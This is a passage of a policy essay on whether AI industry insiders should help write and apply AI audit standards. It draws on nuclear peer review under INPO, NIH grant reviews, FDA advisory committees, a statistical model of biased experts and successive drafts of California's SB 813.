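The California Chamber of Commerce made a version of this argument against SB 813, a state bill to set up a commission that would write standards for AI audits. Its objection, quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's July 2026 analysis of the bill, was that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards, audit methods and risk assessments in all the fields that use AI, including healthcare, finance, transport and cybersecurity. The Chamber contrasted the commission with established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts in specialised committees over many years.

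The Chamber was right about the seven commissioners. But the version of the bill it opposed already reserved two of the seven seats for businesses that develop or use AI. Filling all seven with engineers would not have solved the problem, because an engineer from a chatbot company knows little about how a hospital's triage software fails. The committee's analyst suggested giving the commission more staff, or having working groups draft individual standards and recommend them to the commissioners. Both would add expertise without changing who votes. The bill already required the commission to convene working groups, but only to gather stakeholders' views.

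If an engineer who runs a filter cannot explain in a written comment or at a hearing why a proposed threshold will fail, she won't be able to explain it at a board meeting either, and the other members will have to take her word for it. This undermines the argument that industry needs board seats because implementation knowledge can't be conveyed through consultation. If the knowledge is that hard to put into words, people who have it belong among the assessors, who examine the system themselves. The weaker claim that consultation is often shallow and badly timed is more plausible, but better consultation would fix that.

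At least one developer seems to think that outside evaluators need only access and answers to their questions. In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposal, also quoted in the committee's analysis, for evaluators with no financial interest in the developer. They would see its unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and question its staff. This is only weak evidence that such an arrangement is enough, because Anthropic may like having evaluators who depend on its answers. The evaluators could also miss whatever they don't know to ask about. An outsider who spends months inside a developer, as embedded evaluators do, would pick up some of that.

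Consultation works well for numbers and for problems that someone has already noticed, but less well for judgements that come from having watched many systems fail. An assessor who has never run a live safeguard may read every document correctly and still not notice that the reviewers have stopped paying attention.

### Whether insiders will tell the truth

Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the Deepwater Horizon's well, had repeatedly found in its own laboratory tests that its cement mixture was unstable. According to the oil spill commission, Halliburton's managers onshore let the job go ahead, apparently without first getting good results. The company had the vital knowledge in writing but did not use it to stop the job.

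The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, had the expertise to write safety standards, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reports that the commission also concluded that this compromised the institute as a "reliable standard-setter". For years, the institute had fought regulatory approaches that other countries already used.

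Selective truth is probably a greater danger than outright lies. In the filter example, a company engineer could truthfully tell the board that its review rule would require more than 5,000 readers, without mentioning that a second filter would bring the number below 120. A sensible board would then drop the rule. Nobody on the board would know to ask about a second filter unless it included someone independent who had built such a system. Excluding industry people might therefore make a board easier for companies to mislead, because companies will still send comments and fewer board members will be able to see what the comments leave out.

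In California, the Chamber and three technology associations opposed the companion bill AB 1405, calling today's AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and short of standards and resources. This argument, too, is roughly true but also convenient for companies facing audits. People are unlikely to train as auditors if nobody requires audits, so if lawmakers wait for more auditors before requiring them, the shortage might never end.

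An engineer whose employer wants the certificate has good reasons to be selective about what she tells the certifier. Whether she is candid depends on the consequences for her and her employer, and one industry has arranged those consequences unusually well.

### How nuclear plants inspect one another

The American nuclear industry offers a strong example in favour of using insiders as assessors. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. By December, the country's nuclear utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants and sets standards above what the law requires. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

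INPO describes itself in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator. INPO has about 305 permanent employees. About a third of its technical staff are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months at a time, and it expected to borrow some 650 more people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. Its board consists of its chief executive and the heads of member utilities, who approve the dues that pay for most of its $110 million budget.

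INPO teams visit each plant about every two years, and the full peer reviews typically involve 18 to 25 people. The oil spill commission, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, described how a review worked in 2011:

- For two weeks the team studied data that the plant had sent in advance.
- It then spent two weeks at the site, examining operations, maintenance and engineering. Every review included watching operators in simulator exercises, and where possible the team also observed start-ups, shutdowns and major planned changes.
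- Writing the report took another week, and a further week might go on discussing it with INPO's president.

About a third of the team were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on long-term loan, and the rest were peers who came from other plants just for that review. These visitors knew how a plant works, but they did not have to defend this one because none could come from the utility under inspection. INPO discouraged box-ticking. Its teams still give the utility's chief executive the sort of knowledge that documents convey badly, in informal comments that INPO itself describes as subjective and often intuitive.

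INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5. At the time of the commission's study, INPO's president read the ratings aloud in private once a year to all the utilities' chief executives, and any chief executive with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. If a utility ignores INPO, INPO can go to the utility's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend the utility's membership.

INPO can put real pressure on a utility, but that pressure can take years to work. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees sleeping on the job. INPO helped force out the utility's leadership in 1988, after the plant had shut down.

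### What the reviews achieved

American nuclear plants have improved greatly since 1979. INPO reports that the median plant produces more than 93% of its potential output, and that workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near their lowest ever. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, a book-length study of the industry after Three Mile Island, judged its self-regulation a surprising success. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, attributes INPO's effectiveness partly to its practice of dealing with workers, managers and executives separately. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told E&E News that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Nieh has also used the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections, so he has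 a reason to praise INPO.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because it covers every plant and so there are no similar American plants without it to compare. Camacho mentions 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That supports the case, but the result depends on an assumption about what would have happened without INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, lists INPO as one cause among several, including the utilities' own safety cultures and a strong, independent regulator. The plants whose owners Lochbaum found blind to their own failings were all INPO members.

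INPO's secrecy makes the question harder. Members may not share its reports outside their organisations, and they try to keep them out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only because they know the information will stay private, which is believable. The regulator still gets some information, since INPO must make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules it finds, and NRC staff may observe some reviews if the plant agrees. But people who live near a plant cannot learn its rating.

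Outside researchers have no good way to check the claims either. INPO's January 2025 account describes its goal of halving serious equipment and operating failures by 2030 as "proving to be challenging". A year later its executive vice president, Jeff Place, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that the industry had beaten its annual targets for this every year. Both statements may be true.

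Secrecy is an even bigger drawback for AI certification, because buyers have to be able to see the result. INPO gets candid answers by keeping its verdicts from the public, so strictly speaking it is not a certification body. If a scheme published every finding about a chatbot, the engineers who run it might answer less honestly, but a scheme that published nothing would not help a hospital decide whether to buy the chatbot.

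Jack Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, thinks the big utilities control INPO, which has no competitors. In his view it has become bloated and obsessed with paperwork, and has no reason to weigh costs against safety. He also doubts that the big utilities want to make room for new companies. His complaint resembles Peltzman's worry about rules that large firms can afford and small ones can't. It also shows that a body full of insiders need not be lenient.

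### What AI lacks, and what it has

American nuclear operators have a financial reason to want the truth about each other's plants. Reddy explains that under the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents, each operator must buy the maximum available private insurance and then owes further payments if any operator has a major accident. A badly run plant can therefore cost utilities in other states money. A separate insurer, which the utilities own together, covers damage to the plants themselves. It can see INPO's ratings and charges less for plants with good ones. This pressure is limited because, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes, the law also caps total liability for radiation damage at the insurance available to the industry.

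AI developers have nothing like this. If one developer's model caused a disaster, its rivals would not share the bill and might gain its customers. An engineer on loan from a rival would have less reason than a nuclear peer to help fix a problem, and more reason to publicise it or copy the fix. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests compulsory insurance through a mutual that the developers would own, which would give them a common interest in preventing disasters. Without something of that kind, an AI certifier would lack INPO's main guarantee of honesty.

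Shared reputation is a weaker substitute. Nuclear companies know that one accident can damage them all. After Fukushima in 2011, an expected American revival stalled and Germany gave up nuclear power. A catastrophe might do the same to AI. But a company can also skimp on safety and leave the others to protect the industry's reputation. The same paper argues that frontier developers are neglecting rare disasters because they are racing each other, and cites reports that some rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. It adds that companies handle such risks better in mature industries that have already had catastrophes. Nuclear utilities, for example, founded INPO only after a meltdown.

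INPO also works alongside a government regulator. The NRC licenses plants, inspects them and can punish them, so a utility that fails to satisfy INPO still has to deal with the government. The oil spill commission insisted that industry policing can only supplement government regulation, and gave examples of voluntary schemes that failed in its place. In 2004 the American securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme in 2008, and its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities promised to manage toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, and the environmental regulator stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash slurry. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants, so it belonged both to INPO, one of the best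 self-policing schemes in the country, and to one of the worst. The presence of the NRC was a large part of the difference.

No American agency yet has comparable statutory powers over AI developers. Every major developer except xAI belongs to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an essay in Lawfare, points out that the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Still, the small number of developers favours copying INPO, because peer pressure works best in a group small enough for all the chief executives to meet. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied similar bodies in aviation and nuclear power and concluded that voluntary schemes can be useful in governing AI.

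The newest nuclear companies show how a club like INPO might work with AI firms. Frontier AI developers compete on secret methods and depend on investors, so they look more like nuclear start-ups than the old utilities. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. Place told Gallier that new reactor developers want to protect their intellectual property, and INPO is drafting nondisclosure agreements so that it can talk to them.

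INPO also owes some of its expertise to good pay. It sets salaries by comparison with the industry's, which it can afford because the utilities fund it, and about two-thirds of its technical staff are permanent. The Lawfare essay proposes industry funding for an AI body for the same reason. A certifier could therefore get much of the knowledge by hiring experienced people as permanent staff and having them give up their shares, without using serving employees of AI companies. This would be very expensive in AI, and if developers paid for it, their funding would create the same problem of influence as their fees.

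Even INPO gives outsiders the majority where its judgement carries legal weight. Federal rules require nuclear plants to train their staff properly, and the NRC relies on INPO's system to approve the training programmes. INPO staff and visiting peers examine a programme, but a five-member panel decides whether to approve it, and three of the panel's members must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC nominates some of the people eligible to serve and checks the process every year.

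## When an expert with an interest improves a decision

Utility employees can hold at most two of the five votes on the nuclear training panel. Whether two is too many depends on how much more they know than the other three members and how much their interests bias their judgment. A simple model can weigh these factors against each other by applying standard statistics to an invented board.

### How much an expert should count

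Suppose a certification board has to set the pass mark for a chatbot safety test, and nobody knows the right mark. The outside members' estimate is unbiased, with variance V (its average squared error). One industry expert has run such systems for years, so her random errors have a smaller variance, s². But she leans towards leniency by b points, and the board doesn't know how large b is.

If the board gives her estimate a weight w, gives the outsiders' estimate the remaining 1 − w, and the two sets of random errors are unrelated, the expected squared error of the final mark is

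w²(b² + s²) + (1 − w)²V

The first part comes from her bias and noise, the second from the outsiders' noise. The total is lowest when

w = V / (V + b² + s²)

If V = 4 and s² = 1, the outsiders are typically off by two points and the expert's random error is typically one point. Without her, the expected squared error is 4.

| Expert's bias (b) | Best weight | Error at the best weight | Error at equal weight |
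|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

If an expert with a bias of 3 decided alone, her error would be 10, much worse than the outsiders' 4. But a board that combines her estimate with theirs and gives hers the best weight cuts its error to about 2.9. An expert with a bias of 5 can still help a little, but a board that averages her estimate with the outsiders' nearly doubles its error compared with using the outsiders alone.

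In this model, giving the expert some weight always helps, however biased she is, unless the outsiders make no errors. At small weights, the harm she does is smaller than the benefit of relying less on the outsiders, because the harm grows with the square of her weight and the benefit grows roughly in proportion to it. But if she has more than twice the best weight, the board does better without her. For a bias of 5, that limit is about 0.27.

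Anyone who favours total exclusion therefore has to appeal to something the model leaves out, and the first candidate is that the board has to guess b. Suppose it guesses 1, gives the expert two-thirds of the weight, and the truth is 5. The error is then 12, three times what the outsiders would have managed alone. If it makes the opposite mistake, guessing 5 when the truth is 1, the error is about 3.0 instead of the 1.3 it could have had. Trusting too much costs far more than trusting too little, so a board that has no idea how biased its experts are should start them on a low weight. (If the board knew that the expert always came in three points too low, it could add three points and treat her as unbiased. Only the unpredictable part of a bias does lasting harm.)

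The model also treats a mark that is too lenient as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount. If leniency can kill people and strictness only costs money, the expert should get less weight than the formula gives her.

Extra industry members help very little if they share a bias, because averaging their views reduces only their random errors. With a bias of 3, consulting ten such experts instead of one lowers the best achievable error only from 2.86 to 2.78. Each extra seat also gives the shared bias more weight in the decision. On a board of seven equal voices, if the outsiders' joint error stays at 4 however many there are, two industry seats are almost exactly right for a bias of 3. For a bias of 5, one seat is about right and two are worse than none. Nobody has measured the actual bias, so it is unclear whether the two business seats out of seven in the earlier version of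 SB 813 were wise.

Members with conflicting interests can partly cancel out each other's biases. A developer who wants a low pass mark and an insurer who wants a high one will do less harm together than two developers.

### When the expert knows how much she counts

The formula assumes that the expert's bias is fixed, like that of a thermometer that reads low, but a person can adjust her figure to the weight it gets. Suppose she wants the final mark to be three points too low and knows that her figure will count for 0.29. She can get that result by naming a figure 10.5 points too low. The board's expected squared error is then about 11, and its choice of weight has not protected it from her bias.

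A sensible board would expect this and discount her figure, and she would then exaggerate more. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the standard model of this problem in 1982. Suppose the board knows only that the right mark is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The expert knows the right mark exactly but wants one 10 points lower. The board can't believe any exact figure she gives, because if it did, she would name a lower one.

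She can still be believed if she says only whether the right mark is above or below 70. The board then picks the middle of the range she names, which is 35 for below and 85 for above. When the right mark is exactly 70, she would like 60, which is 25 points from either choice, so she gains nothing by lying. When it is lower she prefers 35, and when it is higher she prefers 85, so she tells the truth there too. Her answer cuts the board's expected squared error from about 833 to about 308, but she knows the exact mark and has no credible way to pass it on. If she wanted the mark 25 points too low, even a vague answer would be worthless.

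On this account, a board should trust interested experts more on broad questions than on exact thresholds, but many of a certification body's decisions are about thresholds. This is less of a problem when the board can check the experts' claims. In the chatbot filter example, the certifier could verify the figures behind the engineer's workload estimate, but would find it much harder to check a claim that no better filter exists.

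A member's influence can't be described as a weight if she can block a decision. Suppose no pass mark exists yet, which amounts to a mark of 0, and the right mark is 60. A member who prefers 50 will not block 60, because 60 is much closer to her preference than 0 is. A member who prefers 20 will block anything above 40. A blocking vote is therefore harmless if the member's bias is mild but very harmful if it is strong, particularly in a new field, where there is often no existing rule. The effect also depends on what the vote can block. If a certificate needs unanimous approval, a lenient insider has no special power, but a rival of the applicant has a great deal.

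### Grant reviewers who know the applicants

The model assumes that insiders are both better informed and biased. The economist Danielle Li tested this on medical research grants, and her study is probably the best evidence for letting experts with conflicts of interest take part. Panels of scientists review applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the scientists who understand a proposal best often work on the same problem.

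An early draft, Li's *Information, Bias, and Efficiency in Expert Evaluation* (2012), linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. To separate the reviewers' influence from the applicants' merit, she compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different mixes of permanent and temporary members, since permanent members have more influence. In the appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, applicants with more permanent members citing them look statistically similar in quality to those with more temporary ones, so a gap in their success suggests that the reviewers caused it. According to Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, the 2012 draft found that each additional related permanent member raised an application's chance of funding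 by about 3%.

The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), also measured reviewers' knowledge, using the citations each project later earned as a measure of its quality. Committees with a close reviewer were biased towards the applicant's field, but they were also better at telling strong projects from weak ones. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that barring close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

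Li writes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. A 3% difference is hardly a reason to give insiders control, but it shows that a strict conflict rule can make decisions worse, a possibility that people who write such rules seldom consider.

This evidence may not apply well to AI certification. The reviewers favored a subject, but their salaries and shares didn't depend on the grant, so they were probably less biased than a developer would be. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because they come largely from the close reviewers' own field. Finally, a bad certificate may hurt people who had no part in the decision, while a bad grant wastes money.

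Li also worried about harms that the 3% figure does not include. She told Love that researchers who expect a biased panel may put less effort into their work and their applications. She told the American Economic Association that a clubby field can put off newcomers. Similarly, a small AI company might not seek a certificate from a board full of its larger rivals.

### Drug advisers and the companies they know

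The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more than 30 advisory committees of outside experts. The committees discuss new drugs in public and often vote on questions such as whether to approve one, though the FDA makes the final decision. Many members have worked for drug companies as consultants or speakers, or own their shares.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, studied 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011. She compared members' votes with the financial interests they had reported. Members whose only tie was to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favor than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49). If a member with no ties had an even chance of backing the drug, the tied member would have about a 60% chance. For members who sat on an advisory board for that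 company alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would raise an even chance to about 83%.

Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties (the odds ratio was 1.16, a difference that could easily be chance). However, The Milbank Quarterly's press release *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that members who had taken fees from the company and its competitors were less likely to support the company than members with no ties.

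Pham-Kanter's result fits the idea that biases in different directions cancel out. A consultant who works for five AI developers may therefore be a safer judge of one developer's chatbot than a consultant who works only for that developer. But this reasoning does not apply to writing requirements, because her five clients would all have the same interest.

Pham-Kanter's study has two weaknesses as evidence for exclusion. Companies may hire advisers who already think well of their drugs, so the fees may not have caused the advisers' opinions. Unlike Li, Pham-Kanter also had no later results against which to check the decisions, so some members with financial ties may have voted for a drug because they understood it better.

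*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence that members' financial conflicts affect their votes, and some of the studies found no significant link. The clearest pattern was among people who only speak at the public hearings. Those with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to testify in the drug's favour, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Barring people with conflicts from the committee would not stop them from testifying.

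### The ban on company employees

In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced that employees of companies the agency regulates could no longer serve as official committee members wherever the law let him exclude them. He said their membership was a "cozy relationship" that worried many Americans. The FDA said employees could still attend meetings and present their views, and it allowed rare exceptions where only a company employee had the necessary expertise.

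The FDA's rule affected very few decisions, because the industry representatives on its advisory committees had no vote. Federal law also requires an industry representative on many of the committees, and pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* predicted a muted effect for both reasons. Inside Health Policy's *In Vague Announcement, FDA Says It Will Cut Ad Comm Conflicts* (2025) quotes an expert who called the policy "an announcement of nothing" because it was so vague and so close to existing practice. Another researcher feared that the agency would fill the seats with less qualified people who shared the administration's views.

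Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, generally supported a fresh look at industry influence. But she told BioSpace in *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* that the harder conflicts were those of the scientific members, who vote, unlike the industry representatives. She also said that a ban would deprive the committees of someone who can point out that a recommendation is impractical or would cause manufacturing or supply problems. The company whose drug is under review is also in the room, but it generally can't raise such points unless a member asks.

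Makary wanted patients and caregivers to have a bigger role. They know things that company employees don't, but they can have industry ties too. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group had money from the company whose drug was under review. Members often did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting, so a committee that knows an industry representative's bias may still give full weight to a patient whose charity depends on the applicant.

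These votes can change a committee's advice. According to Kanter and Mankowitz, at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous. In May 2025, the cancer drugs committee voted 5 to 4 that the benefits of a bladder cancer drug from UroGen did not outweigh its risks. One changed vote would have reversed that advice, though the FDA approved the drug anyway.

The FDA's test for its voting scientists looks much like the weighting model. The agency can bar a member with a financial conflict from a meeting, or grant her a waiver if the interest is too small to matter or the need for her expertise outweighs the conflict. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the FDA issued 2,566 invitations for the 17 drug committees that do not focus on opioids between June 2018 and September 2024, recused members 123 times and granted 51 waivers. The cancer committee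 accounted for 24 of the waivers and 57 of the recusals, perhaps because so many cancer specialists work with drug companies.

But a waiver, unlike the model, gives a conflicted member either a full say or none. The public also can't see how the FDA decides. GAO found that the agency still had not issued guidance that Congress had required more than 13 years earlier, and that it had withdrawn its old guidance in 2019.

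Nobody can yet tell whether the ban improved the committees' advice, because so much else changed. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reported an investment bank's count of seven committee meetings in 2025, down from an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. The FDA went against the advice in three of the seven cases, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024. A hiring freeze also kept the FDA from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for one session.

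Makary has since left. Turow (2026), in *FDA Leadership Upheaval*, pointed out that a successor could easily undo policies he had made without formal rules. This policy has survived so far. When the FDA renewed the cancer committee in August 2026, it barred current employees of regulated companies from serving, except where a statute requires an industry representative (*Advisory Committee; Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal*, 2026). In September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new scientific and consumer members. As of December, the agency again has only an acting commissioner, according to Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*.

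### Whether the answer changes with the job

If insiders should get more say where outsiders know little, and less where their own stake is large, the right weight will differ between jobs within the same certification body. When the board is drafting a test, outsiders may know little (V = 4) and the same expert, with s² = 1, may have a modest stake (b = 1), which gives her a weight of 0.67. When the board is ruling on her own employer's certificate and has the test results, outsiders know more (V = 1) and her stake is large (b = 5), so her weight falls to 0.04, and it is simpler to exclude her from the decision.

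Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, reached a similar view by comparing nine auditing regimes, most of them American, including aircraft certification, radio devices, company accounts and medical software. They divided an audit into developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it. Government bodies did more of the work where the subject was more "critical", meaning that the risks were uncertain, outsiders could be badly hurt, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation, government is heavily involved at every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and government only judges the auditors.

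Stein and colleagues found that government and the plants share the work of auditing cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Everyone involved, including the plants, helps develop the audit. Government and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, but only government judges it. This is roughly the arrangement that follows from the weighting model, with insiders contributing most at the start and nothing to the verdict.

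For advanced AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could audit a company's governance and security, and run tests that only send prompts and read the answers.

The evidence for all this is thin. Stein and colleagues say that they describe how regimes work and do not measure whether the regimes work well. Nine cases can show a pattern in what governments do, but that pattern may come from history or lobbying. Some of the measurements are also rough. For example, they gauge the uncertainty of a risk by the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft.

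The pollution auditors in Gujarat cheated at the middle step, collecting evidence. This suggests that evidence collection may not be the safest step to hand to private firms paid by the audited company, even though it seems to need the least judgement.

In the weighting model, uncertainty about risks is a reason to give an interested expert more weight, because it makes the outsiders' estimates worse. If their typical error doubles from two points to four, the best weight for an expert with a bias of 3 rises from 0.29 to 0.62. Stein and colleagues, by contrast, treat uncertain risks as a reason to favour independence over efficiency. The most advanced AI combines deep uncertainty, which is a reason to listen to insiders, with high stakes, which are a reason to keep them at a distance.

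Stein and colleagues would avoid this by making the outsiders better informed. They want public bodies to hire technical staff and run audits themselves, and they estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people. This approach would reduce V without adding bias, so it would be better than any choice of weight if governments can recruit the staff at AI industry salaries.

Developments in the United States since 2024 have moved away from this plan. The paper addressed governments deciding whether their new AI safety institutes should test models themselves. California's SB 813 instead relies on private verifiers under government oversight, as the FRONTIER Act would. Private assessors have also begun to get the close access that the paper treated as most sensitive, as Accenture's evaluators will at Anthropic. In the paper's scheme, assessors chosen by the audited company are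 the least independent outsiders.

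## Industry seats, staff and money in AI laws and bills

California, Illinois and members of Congress have written laws or drafts on who may assess AI developers, and none of them excludes industry entirely. A proposed Californian commission came closest. Its eight members could not work for AI companies or directly own shares in them, but the legislature abandoned the plan before it took effect. The European Union bars people with ties to AI providers from one panel of experts, but that panel does not do any certification.

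California's record is the most useful because its legislators tried four arrangements in about eighteen months, and much of the argument over them is in writing.

### Independence without a definition

By late March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney had replaced the text of California's SB 813 with a plan for private certifiers called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". An organisation would send the state's Attorney General its plan for judging AI models, and could issue certificates if the Attorney General approved. Developers would have had a strong reason to want a certificate, because it would have been a defence to lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by the certified model, unless the misconduct was intentional.

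A certificate that valuable puts a lot of pressure on whoever grants it, and the bill did little to protect the certifier. The Attorney General had to consider each applicant's "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the April hearing, notes that the bill set no threshold and listed no factors to consider. Every certifier had to audit its own board, its funding and its use of civil society representatives once a year and report the results. The Attorney General had no other set way of learning that a certifier had grown too close to the companies.

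The bill was also lax about competence. An applicant could tailor its plan to one part of the AI market, but its certificates would be valid in every part. For example, an organisation that knew only medical software could have certified the software for self-driving lorries.

Fathom, the nonprofit behind the model legislation on independent verification, sponsored the bill, meaning that it promoted the bill from outside the legislature. It told the committee that only a handful of organisations probably had the expertise to qualify, and that it was one of them. A coalition of consumer and technology groups wrote that Fathom might be the only one. An organisation that expects to apply for a licence has a stake in the licensing criteria, much as a developer has a stake in the pass mark. This is not evidence that Fathom bent the criteria, and somebody with expertise had to propose them. But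 barring every AI developer from the process would not have removed this conflict of interest.

The California Chamber of Commerce complained about "the exclusion of industry participation" in certification bodies, and feared this would leave out people who know how requirements work at scale and across many uses. TechNet, a technology trade association, added that academic approaches tend to emphasize companies' public disclosures and overlook their internal testing and product safeguards.

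The bill excluded nobody, and its test was so vague that an Attorney General could have approved a certifier with three developers on its board, or refused one because its chief scientist used to work at Google. The trade groups worried about a strict reading and the consumer groups, who asked for clear and enforceable definitions, about a lax one. Both concerns were reasonable, since the test's effect would depend on how an Attorney General applied it.

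McNerney agreed to amendments that would require the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules, under which certifiers would report on their directors, donors and income from certification. The amendments also reduced the defence to lawsuits to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could overturn with evidence. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0.

### A commission closed to AI companies

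In January 2026 McNerney gave the Attorney General's job to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. He was probably responding to several groups that had doubted the Attorney General's office had the money or technical knowledge to judge certifiers, and to the Chamber, which had asked for a state body with technical expertise.

CalMatters has the text of this version, in which the governor would choose six of the eight members: one who understood the products of small AI companies, one who understood frontier models, an ethicist, and one representative each of civil society, workers, and educational and research institutions. The Attorney General and the state's director of emergency services, or their delegates, would take the other two seats.

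The members had to follow strict rules:

- They could not work for a developer or deployer of AI.
- They could not own shares in a company that did a significant part of its business in developing AI, except through a mutual fund or exchange-traded fund.
- For a year after leaving, they could not take a job with a certifier or apply to become one.

This is the strictest exclusion rule in any version of SB 813, but two of the seats still required a "comprehensive understanding" of AI models. The governor would have had to find people with that knowledge who had given up their industry jobs and shares. That is possible, though the pay was $100 a day plus expenses, and former employees of private AI companies often cannot sell their shares quickly.

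The ban on working for a deployer covered far more people than it appears to. The bill defined a deployer as anyone who "implements, integrates, or makes operational" an AI model in the state. A university that runs a chatbot for its students fits this definition, so a serving professor could not have taken the seat for universities. The state government also uses AI, so on a literal reading even the Attorney General was ineligible. The drafters can't have meant this, but so many organisations now use AI that a ban on "industry" will exclude almost everyone with a job unless it specifies which kinds of company are covered.

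The rule on later employment had the opposite fault. A commissioner had to wait a year before joining a certifier but could join a developer such as OpenAI immediately. This had some logic, because the commission would judge certifiers and had no direct power over developers. But a frontier developer could offer a far larger salary than any certifier and had an obvious interest in which certifiers the commission approved.

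The certifiers faced no comparable rules. The commission still had to weigh their independence from the AI industry, but the bill still set no threshold, and the certifiers still audited themselves. The earlier version had required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules, while the amended bill only allowed the commission to write them. It also dropped the presumption that protected developers in court. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

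### Two seats for AI businesses

By June 2026 the commission's job and members had changed. In the January version it would have approved certifiers and compared the standards they wrote, but in the June version it would write the standards itself, in two tiers. A minimum tier would test whether a system met state law, and an advanced tier whether it went well beyond it.

The new commission had seven seats. One was for a business with more than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI, and another was for such a business with fewer than 100. The others were for an academic with experience of AI safety research, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the president of the state accountancy board and the Attorney General. The bill no longer included the bans on AI employment and shareholding, which would have conflicted with reserving two seats for AI businesses. It put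 no narrower rule in their place, such as a duty to step aside from decisions about one's own employer, although California's general ethics law for public officials would presumably still have applied.

Technology groups had said for more than a year that the bill left industry out. The bill's findings now stated that safety standards benefit from people with technical, economic, legal and workforce perspectives. This is a better argument for letting industry help write standards than for letting it help certify, and it fits the change in the commission's job.

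However, the seats did not guarantee any implementation knowledge. Because the businesses could develop or merely deploy AI, a supermarket chain that schedules its shifts with AI could have filled one. The January version required the governor to appoint people who understood frontier models and did not work for an AI company. The June version required him to appoint people who did work for an AI company, and it dropped the January requirement that every member have qualifications and skills in AI technology or policy. If industry seats are meant to bring in knowledge, the January wording served that purpose better.

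In July the bill came before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), records two more changes to the seats. The advocacy group Encode did not want the governor to control nearly every appointment, so the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee were each given one to make. The seat for the president of the accountancy board, who regulates accountants, went instead to a practising accountant who represents the profession and has experience providing assurance on AI and other technology.

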